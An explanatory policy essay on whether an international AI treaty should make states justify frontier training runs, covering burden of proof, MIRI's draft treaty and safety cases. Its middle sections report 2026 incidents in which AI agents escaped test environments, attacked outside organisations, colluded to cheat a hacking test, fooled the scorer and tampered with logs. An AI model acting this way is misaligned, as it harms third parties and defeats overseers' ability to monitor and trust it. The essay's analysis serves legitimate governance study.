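# Should an international AI agreement require states to justify frontier training?

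## What it would mean for a state to justify a training run

Developers build the most capable artificial intelligence models in single, very large computations called training runs. Governments and researchers have begun to discuss international rules for such models, and any rules for training runs would have to settle who bears the burden of proof. An agreement could require a state that trains one of the largest models, or hosts a company that does, to show other states why the run is acceptable. Or it could let the state train until someone else shows that the run is unacceptable.

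Suppose the government of Ruritania, an invented country, plans a training run larger than almost any before it and announces that the model is for medicine and science. Its neighbours have no evidence that this is false, but they can't confirm it from the announcement alone. How much more should Ruritania have to tell them, and what should happen if it refuses?

### What a run is, and what its size leaves out

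A model of this kind is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a passage of text into an output such as the next word. At the start the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. A computer feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks where a program or a person scores the answers, which is how it gets good at things like writing code.

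The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment (token) in the text, with about two used to predict the token and four to work out how to correct the parameters. If Ruritania's model has 2 trillion parameters and its text has 83 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (8.3 × 10^13), or about 10^27 FLOP. Calculating from the hardware gives the same total if 200,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for a little under five months.

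People who draft rules favor FLOP, the number of operations used in training, because a regulator can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they will run, before training starts and without looking inside the model. Bigger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, but FLOP is only a stand-in for capability because better methods get more out of the same number of operations.

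The computation in a training run doesn't show what the model is for, because one run produces a general model and the owner decides afterwards how to use it. A report by IFP, an American policy think tank, lists cures for diseases among the possible benefits of more advanced AI. The same report cites research in which existing models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The biology a model needs to help cure diseases includes much of what it needs to design viruses and troubleshoot laboratory work. Ruritania's announcement could be sincere in January and out of date by June if its defence ministry asked for a copy of the model.

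A training run can also produce a dangerous model when nobody has a bad purpose. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A truthful statement of the models' intended purpose would not have alerted anyone to this danger.

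### Five duties

People who want Ruritania to "justify" its run may be asking for very different things. Five possible demands follow, from the least to the most burdensome.

| Duty | What Ruritania must do | When it may start the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Tell the other parties when, where and how large the run will be | Once it has sent the notice |
| Purpose | Add what the model is for | Once it has named a purpose, however vague |
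| Evidence | Hand over material that others can check, such as budgets, data plans, test results and lists of who will have access | Once it has handed over the file, even if others find it weak |
| Waiting | Hold the run while a reviewing body studies the file | When the body approves, or when a deadline passes without a refusal |
| Ban unless approved | Obtain a positive decision | Only after a yes |

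Ruritania can easily give notice of a training run and state its purpose. Doing so gives its neighbours a date and a place to watch, and a statement on record that they can compare with its later conduct. But a state that only has to name a purpose does not have to justify the run. Affirmative justification is a duty to give reasons and evidence, and the run may not go ahead if the state fails to give them. It therefore begins with the duty to provide evidence.

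Under both a duty to wait and a ban, Ruritania must ask a reviewing body before it trains, but the two rules differ when the body fails to answer. If the body's twelve members split six to six, a duty to wait lets Ruritania switch on its chips once the deadline passes, while a ban keeps them idle for as long as the split lasts. The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, is at the stricter end of this range, with the ban.

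Each of the five duties also involves two choices about what the reasons must cover and when the duty falls due. An agreement could require proof of safety but no account of purpose, for instance through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The duty could fall due before training, before release, or only after something has gone wrong. A test required only before release can take place after the training run, so "mandatory testing" can be a lighter demand than it sounds.

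Arms control offers a precedent for requiring states to justify what they possess. In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins, of types and in quantities, "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article sets this test instead of listing banned agents, so a flask of anthrax bacteria can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in an arsenal. A rule like this is purpose-based, meaning that it allows or forbids an activity according to what the activity is for. Under a purpose-based rule for AI, the legality of Ruritania's 10^27 FLOP run would depend on whether medicine and science really require a run of that kind and size.

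### Who has to prove what

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of production requires a party to offer evidence, and a party that offers none loses at once. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge still cannot decide after considering all the evidence.

Different parties can carry the two burdens. An agreement could require Ruritania to hand over its files, because nobody else has them, but leave the accusers to persuade the reviewing body that the run is unacceptable. Or it could require the accusers to first present some sign of trouble, such as satellite pictures of a military unit moving into the data centre, and only then require Ruritania to persuade the body that the run is acceptable. So a proposal to put "the burden" on the state that trains is incomplete unless it specifies which burden.

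The standard of proof is how sure the reviewing body has to be. "More likely than not" is a low standard, and the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials is a high one. Let *p* be the probability, in the body's judgement, that Ruritania's run is acceptable, and let *s* be the standard, also written as a probability. There are two possible rules:

- If Ruritania carries the burden of persuasion, the run goes ahead only when *p* is at least *s*.
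- If the accusers carry it, the run stops only when 1 − *p* is at least *s*.

The higher the standard *s*, the more cases depend on who carries the burden. With *s* just above 0.5, these rules agree on nearly every case. With *s* at 0.9, they give opposite results for every *p* between 0.1 and 0.9. A body that thought the run 70% likely to be acceptable would then have to block it under the first rule and allow it under the second.

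The right standard depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose that allowing a bad run does harm *H*, that blocking a good run loses benefit *B*, and that *p* is the probability that the run is good. Allowing the run is the better bet when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*). Someone who thinks the harm is nine times the benefit should want 90% confidence before Ruritania starts, while someone who thinks the two are equal should accept anything over 50%. Much of the disagreement about justification is probably about the sizes of *H* and *B*, even when it is put in legal terms.

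If the evidence is inconclusive, the reviewing body could allow a smaller run, or one that stops halfway for tests, instead of simply approving or refusing the whole run. The agreement must still set a default, because states often have no judge to turn to. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives an example. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and China rejected the accusation as groundless. With no agreed judge, and no agreed burden or standard of proof, each government can keep believing its own account.

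### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

None of the main diplomatic texts of autumn 2026 requires a state to justify a particular training run to other states. Several impose lighter duties or require companies to provide evidence.

The most ambitious is a call that a group of national leaders issued on 21 September, though accounts differ on how many countries signed it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. That figure may count Finland twice, or another country may have signed in between, as the call remained open for signature.

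The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks. This would require evidence from companies rather than states, and the evidence would concern a model's safety, not the purpose of training it. The duty would apply only after training, so Ruritania could complete its run first. The leaders also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, which would give notice only after the event. Their most far-reaching request is for UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Such an institution might one day receive justifications, though the power to convene states is much weaker than the power to approve a run.

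Stanciuc noted who was missing: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

The White House took a different route, releasing the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with some of the leading AI companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that charts a path toward self-regulation. A voluntary standard between a government and its own industry gives other states no grounds for a claim, whether the government is America's or Ruritania's.

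Britain, France and Japan did sign the next text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It lists nine states and nine companies as signatories on 9 November, and again neither the United States nor China is among them. The developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot of discretion. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training.

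One Paris commitment applies earlier in a model's development than the September call does. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards "across the model lifecycle", which presumably includes training. But each country's own authorities set or recognise the standards and oversee compliance, so Ruritania's regulator would be judging Ruritania's run. The arrangement is even odder for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which signed although their home government did not.

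On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could contain any of the five duties. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, according to Stanciuc.

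### The talks between the United States and China

An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the states where, according to Lim and Kok, developers make the world's most powerful models. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman as saying that officials from the two countries held a separate first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade consultations. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The next round was set for November, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

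The channel is a narrow duty of notice. One government alerts the other after something serious has happened, but it need not have mentioned the training run that produced the model. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that one advantage of the mechanism is that the two sides don't have to trust each other first. Others doubted that anyone would use it well, and earlier hotlines have a patchy record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

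US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had slightly raised expectations for November. He said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, in remarks reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not require either side to apply those methods to a particular training run and show the other the results.

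Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional summit (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump argued that rules might hold back innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The only specific result on AI came from Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

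The pledge covers the use of AI but not its training, so Ruritania could make and keep the same promise while training any model it liked.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. AsiaOne's report describes the leaders' agreement but mentions no separate session of officials, and no public announcement of one seems to have followed. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid gains in AI capability, and to prepare ways for each side to check what the other does. Without such checks, a duty of evidence between the two countries would only require them to exchange documents that neither could test.

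## The case for requiring justification before training

Ruritania's neighbours can photograph its data centre from orbit, estimate how much electricity it draws and count the chips the country has imported. From these they can work out roughly how large a training run the country could do. But they can't tell whether the finished model will design drugs, break into banks or do both, because the building looks the same in each case. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear weapon has an obviously dangerous purpose and a power station a useful one, while an AI model becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful.

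Ruritania has the training code, the data, the results of smaller trial runs and the list of ministries that have asked for a copy of the model. It can easily hand these over, whereas its neighbours could get them only by spying. This is a good reason to give Ruritania the burden of production.

Suppose Ruritania wants to train a frontier model. Its engineers know more about the project than its neighbours do, but that is not yet a reason to give Ruritania the burden of persuasion, because the engineers don't know exactly what the model will be able to do either. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why. Developers use "scaling laws", formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how well a bigger model will guess the next word. It is notoriously hard to work out from that score how good the model will be at real tasks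 such as hacking or doing research. The formulas also assume fixed methods and data, while both are improving quickly. Ruritania's neighbours could therefore read every file it has and still be unsure what the model will be able to do.

Supporters of the duty would still make Ruritania bear that doubt, because a wrong refusal is much easier to undo than a wrong permission. If Ruritania is wrongly refused, it loses some time and can apply again with the same chips, whereas a wrongly permitted run produces a trained model, a file that people can copy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full report on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can stop people from using the powerful models that companies have already published, and try only to prevent large modifications.

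MIRI's main fear is a worse irreversible harm, human extinction. It expects this to happen if developers use present methods to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at all mental tasks. MIRI therefore argues that one reckless project anywhere could cancel out every other state's caution. Many experts consider extinction much less likely than MIRI does, but the point about copying does not depend on MIRI's forecast.

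### Why not wait until release?

The usual argument for requiring justification before training is that a dangerous model can do harm before anyone releases it, though this was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026. If a reviewing body instead let a state train the model and tested it afterwards, it would have an actual model to examine, but the harm might already have happened.

OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face that July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risks. Over one week, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) got around the separation between their test environments and communicated with one another. Within four hours, they found a universal way to cheat on a hacking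 test. They then spent days working together to fool the program that scored them, and tried to tamper with logs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found similar incidents in its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test and got into a real organisation's systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's automated search of 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth case. Anthropic found it later, and a search of 481 million transcripts turned up no others. Anthropic overlooked some of the evidence even though it had all of it, so a state could hand over its files in good faith without knowing what was in them.

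These incidents are good evidence against relying only on checks before release, which is when the leaders' call of September 2026 would require testing. They are much weaker evidence for checks before training. All the attacks began while developers or outside testers were evaluating a model's hacking skills. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. It had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Strict rules for isolating tests would address all of this more directly than a review of training code would.

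In the later stages of a training run, a model attempts tasks that a program scores, and it can act much as it does in a test. It seems plausible that a model that attacks the scoring program in one setting might do so in the other, but the 2026 incidents don't establish this.

### A rule for inconclusive evidence

Suppose the body has read everything and still can't decide. The same weighing of harm against benefit that set the standard of proof then tells it when to refuse. If *q* is the probability that the run ends in disaster, *H* the cost of the disaster and *D* the cost of delaying a harmless run, refusal is the better bet when:

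*q* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *H* is 99 times *D*, the body should refuse any run that it thinks has more than a 1% chance of causing harm. This includes a run that it thinks is 98% likely to be harmless.

The parties would dispute both *D* and *H*. Suppose everyone agrees that Ruritania's model would make some treatments that save 100,000 lives a year available one year sooner, so that *D* is 100,000 lives. They could still disagree about what a disaster would look like.

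| What a disaster would mean | *H* ÷ *D* | Refuse if *q* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks as bad as 400,000 deaths | 4 | 20% |
| A pandemic that kills 9.9 million people | 99 | 1% |
| The death of all 8 billion people | 80,000 | About 1 in 80,000 |

No evidence could show that a training run's risk is below 1 in 80,000. For anyone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously, the rule therefore amounts to a ban on any run that might plausibly cause it.

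*D* is just as hard to estimate. A single refusal may delay treatments by a year, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. If the treatments arrive 30 years late, *D* is 3 million lives and the threshold for the pandemic rises from 1% to 23%. A body that decides one case at a time could make 30 refusals that each seem to do little harm and never count the total. The risks of allowing runs also add up. If the body allowed 100 independent runs with a 1% risk of disaster each, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

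Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. That figure covers all future development, so we can't use it directly as *q* for Ruritania's run. Spread evenly over 1,000 large runs, it comes to about 0.01% each, which is still eight times the extinction line. A critic who thinks the true risk is a hundredth of that would let the run go ahead.

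Even honest governments would probably disagree here, because Ruritania would get most of the benefit while its neighbours shared the danger. This is probably the best reason not to leave the decision to Ruritania alone, whatever the right numbers are.

### The training article in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty puts this caution into legal form. One version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV of that version divides training runs by size. States may train anything below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. They must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency in advance, and they must ban anything larger. They must also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP.

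Scher and colleagues consider a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cluster would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years.

Suppose a group of Ruritanian hospitals wants to train a diagnostic model from scratch with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the upper limit. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would finish the job in about six days. Before training starts, Ruritania must send the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It must also give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data, in this case patient records, with a log of who looked at what and protections against copying. The agency may refuse the run if it gets too little access, and it can request any other document. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the engineers might want to make during training.

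If the agency does not respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval. The hospitals would then wait five times as long for permission as for the model. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so it can turn a duty to wait into a ban. Ruritania may appeal against excessive delays to the agency's director or executive council.

During the run, the agency can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model), and afterwards for the finished model. If its monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause until it decides that training can safely continue. The order can cover a whole class of runs, so the hospitals might have to stop because of something a similar model did in another country. The agency would also need to be careful when it tests the checkpoints, because the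 2026 break-ins began during testing.

The hospitals would face a different limit if they adapted an existing model instead of starting from scratch. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. The hospitals' run is five times that limit.

### Where purpose comes in

The hospitals do not have to tell the agency that their model is for medicine. The training article requires them to report the code, the data and the size of the training run, and an advertising company with a run of the same size would file the same kind of report. The agency could ask for a statement of purpose among its additional documents, but nothing requires it to.

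A medical purpose matters if the hospitals want an exception. The agency's executive council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, in forms the director-general deems safe. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between the two thresholds, which would remove much of the hospitals' uncertainty.

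Ruritania's run, at 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times over the limit. Ruritania could not proceed by filing a report and waiting 30 days, so it would need an exception. Its announcement that the model is for medicine and science would matter here, but probably not much, because the exceptions are for specific activities and this run would produce a general model.

If Ruritania trained the model anyway, it would fall under Article II of the treaty, under which unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The article offers no way to rebut this assumption, and the same clause appears in the full report. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that states could respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, in extreme cases, with targeted cyber or military attacks. States could therefore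 treat a government that broke the limit to cure cancer like one that wanted to build a superintelligence.

### The stricter version

The full report keeps the same thresholds but changes how a run gets approval.

| | Book's website | Full report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Silence for 30 days is enough, unless the agency extends the period | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
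| Training methods | The article has no list of permitted methods | The code may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The treaty's technical body shares it with the United States and China |
| Exceptions | Two-thirds vote of the executive council | The technical body decides, subject to a veto by any council member |

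Under this version, an inspector can block the hospitals' training run by never answering. Either inspector may also withhold approval or demand changes without giving reasons. Because the article sets no standard of proof, the hospitals must make their case without knowing what evidence would be enough.

The one definite test is whether a run uses only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check this because a new technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. If the hospitals' engineers had invented a better way to train diagnostic models, that alone would be grounds to stop them.

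MIRI's draft goes further than affirmative justification by letting officials block a run they have doubts about, but it goes less far because the state doesn't have to argue that the run is acceptable. The state mostly has to provide materials that officials could use to form their own view.

### Are the thresholds too low?

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size cost only about a million dollars, so the ban would apply to far more than the richest companies. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds pointed out that existing laws set much higher ones. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model.

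The reader suspected that legislators had chosen those numbers for political reasons, and MIRI replied that its post concentrates on safety. MIRI concedes that a threshold set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. But nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake hard.

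The comparison ignores the training runs that developers have already completed. By 2025 they had trained about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, and none caused a catastrophe. MIRI itself didn't consider the leading models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense. Its better argument is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If the treaty took two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one that had previously needed about 9 × 10^24, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. This justifies a lower threshold to allow for progress before the treaty starts, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the threshold so low afterwards, because the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

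A clean record is limited evidence that the next run will be safe. If 100 runs each carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would still be a 37% chance that none ended in one. So 100 successes can't show that the next run's risk is below 1%, even if that run resembles the earlier ones. Reviewers would also need to know something about what models of that size can do.

Another reader raised the opposite worry, that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 can do that much computation in about 27 hours, and no government could realistically police runs that small. If the reader is right, a duty to justify large runs would not cover the small runs that are dangerous.

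### Two milder proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same upper limit as in MIRI's later draft, and regulating those between 10^21 and 10^24. The duty in the regulated range differs from the one in MIRI's draft. Anyone who develops or uses a system in that range "must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards". Miotti's examples include security requirements, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

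The words "must show" put a burden of proof on developers, but the treaty leaves each state to regulate its own developers. The Ruritanian hospitals would have to satisfy Ruritania's rules, but Ruritania would not have to defend the hospitals' training run to its neighbours. The hospitals would have to show that they were following the safeguards, which is easier than showing that the model will be safe. The burden is heavier for lifting the ban itself, which an international agency could do on "compelling evidence" that it is possible to build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti requires strong proof to change the general rule, while MIRI's draft also allows exceptions for particular activities.

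Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closer to a duty to justify training, though again within each country. He starts with a rule that companies notify their government before a frontier training run, with 10^26 FLOP as the usual threshold. The hospitals would fall far below that threshold. As models became more capable, regulators could demand a risk assessment, such as a safety case. The assessment would probably cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, its security, and the plans for testing it.

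Regulators might eventually have to approve each run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the evidence is inconclusive and regulators can't be assured that the risks are low enough, Belfield says the run should not happen. He doesn't expect the paperwork to add much of a burden, because companies already assess risks when they plan such expensive projects. Waiting for a decision could cost more. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, Ruritania's 200,000 chips would cost $288 million over 30 days, although running existing models on them could recover some of that.

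American policy has since moved away from even the first of these steps. Belfield drew partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a compute threshold. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records. A Trump order in 2026 set up reviews of AI models, but Persuasion, an online magazine, describes them as voluntary and conducted before deployment.

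Belfield would add international oversight to national regulation. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set common standards and monitor whether countries and companies met them. Countries outside the system could not import the most advanced chips. Ruritania's regulator would judge the case for the 10^27 FLOP run, and Ruritania would have to satisfy the agency that its regulator was doing the job properly.

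## The case for justifying safety instead of purpose

Belfield's regulators would ask how dangerous a model might be rather than what it is for. Suppose Ruritania plans two models. Doctors will use one to choose treatments, but it could also guide an amateur through making a virus. An advertising agency will use the other to write slogans, and it can do little else. A body that judged purposes would probably approve the doctors' model and ask the advertisers why they needed so many chips, whereas a body that judged safety would delay the doctors' model and let the advertisers go ahead.

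A model trained for a good purpose can still behave in ways its developer did not intend. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Reviewers can test a model's abilities, at least roughly, but not a government's intentions. Claims about safety can also go out of date, but probably more slowly than claims about purpose, because changing what a model can do usually takes further training or new software.

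### How a safety case works

A claim of this kind usually takes the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the developer's objective, such as keeping the chance of a disaster below some figure; an argument that the system meets the objective; evidence for that argument; and the conditions under which all this holds. The paper sketches a case for an imaginary model and includes a rule for when the case expires. The case allows for a year of improvements in the software around the model and a certain amount of further training, and the developer must write a new one once the model exceeds either allowance.

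Unlike a set of test results, a safety case includes an argument that the system is safe. If a developer reports that a model failed 500 hacking tests, it must also explain why a model that fails those tests couldn't break into a bank. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. In legal terms, the developer carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

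Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil industry followed in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard notation. Regulators had traditionally told companies how to design their equipment. A company could follow every rule and still run a dangerous plant, because nobody had made it consider how the parts might fail together.

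There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues say this is partly because the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce, and they report that most practitioners consider the method effective.

### A worked example

The diagnostic model that the Ruritanian hospitals want to train is a better example than the government's run, which is 2,000 times larger. The hospitals might be able to promise that their model will be unable to hack. No honest engineer could promise this about the government's model, because frontier models broke into real organisations in 2026.

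Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, provide a plan for such an argument. Several of them worked at the British institute. With some invented numbers, the hospitals' version could go like this:

1. The hospitals claim that their model will not let a person without technical training attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. They choose an unskilled attacker deliberately, because a model that can't help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.
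2. They can't test this on a real power grid, so they use two sets of puzzles, one for finding security weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters, which makes the answers easy to mark.
3. They ask novices and apprentices to try the same puzzles with nothing but internet search. The apprentices solve 10%, so the claim becomes that the model will solve fewer than 10%.
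4. They show that the testers tried hard to get a good score out of the model. The testers gave it tools, trained it on solved examples and let outsiders read the transcripts.

The hospitals must also state their assumptions, such as that the puzzles resemble real attacks and that they have thought of every important kind of attacker. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write down "defeaters", the ways a claim could turn out to be unsupported. For example, testers might pick puzzles the model is bad at because their employer wants to release the model. A foreign intelligence service might have a private collection of software flaws and train the model on it, which the hospitals' testers can't do.

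The template is weakest on new kinds of attack. Developers can't test for these, so they promise to watch for them after release, revise the case if one appears and take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template attaches evidence to the claim without an argument connecting them. They seem to be right, because a plan for reacting to new attacks doesn't show that the model can't make them.

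All of this assumes a finished model, but the hospitals haven't trained theirs yet, so they have to predict its score from smaller trial models. This is the step most likely to fail. Suppose each puzzle takes 20 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A trial model with 1% of the planned computation gets each step right 80% of the time, so it solves 0.80^20, or 1.2%, of the puzzles. One with 10% of the computation gets each step right 85% of the time and solves 3.9%. That tenfold increase in computation raised the score by 2.7 points, so the hospitals expect the next one to do the same and the full model to score 6.6%, safely below the limit.

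The full model then gets each step right 90% of the time, as the single-step trend would suggest, and solves 12.2% of the puzzles. If better tools later raise its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve 36%. The hospitals ran their tests correctly but extrapolated from the wrong trend. A more careful team that had measured single steps would have seen the danger, but only because it knew how the puzzles break down into steps. Nobody knows that for an ability like inventing a new kind of attack.

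### From proposals to published reports

Two papers from 2024 brought this way of thinking into debates about AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. An inability argument, like the hospitals', is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nothing restricted it. A control argument is that the safeguards around the system would prevent it from causing one, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could cause one but won't. A deference argument relies on the judgment of another AI system that people have good reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds in that order as models became more powerful, and warned that trustworthiness arguments would probably require fundamental research advances.

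Inability is the best understood of the four arguments, but it no longer works for the largest models, at least for hacking. This is awkward for an agreement about frontier runs, because Ruritania would instead have to show that its safeguards will hold or that its model will behave safely.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a proposal for regulation. Regulators would name the risks that matter and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. Besides test results, developers could use evidence from inside a model. In one suggested exercise, they would be given perhaps 100 models that behave identically in tests and would have to identify, from the internals alone, which ones have learned to ignore instructions when nobody is checking. Developers could also submit evidence about how they trained the model, who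 can access it, how seriously staff take safety and how the company would respond to an emergency.

The suggested limits vary enormously. The three AI figures below are only illustrations, and Wasil and colleagues cite the nuclear figure from American regulation.

| Source | Event | Highest acceptable chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clymer and colleagues | AI systems cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, during the approved period | 1 in 1,000 |
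| US nuclear regulation | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Wasil and colleagues | Biological weapons made with AI's help cause a major global security risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| Buhl and colleagues | A model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 million a year |

Very low risk limits have a problem that better tests won't solve, because the safety argument itself may be wrong. Suppose a safety case has six independent steps and the reviewers are 99% sure of each. The chance that at least one step fails is still about 6%. If the true risk is 1 in 100 when a step fails, this adds about 0.0006 (0.06 × 0.01) to the total risk, which is about 60 times the limit that Wasil and colleagues use for biological weapons. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical limits for a similar reason. They thought nobody could yet evaluate such limits reliably, and that using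 them would suggest more rigour than developers had.

British safety law requires a company to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest the same rule for AI. The rule works well for a chemical leak, but when extinction is a possible harm, it comes close to a ban, as does weighing harm against delay.

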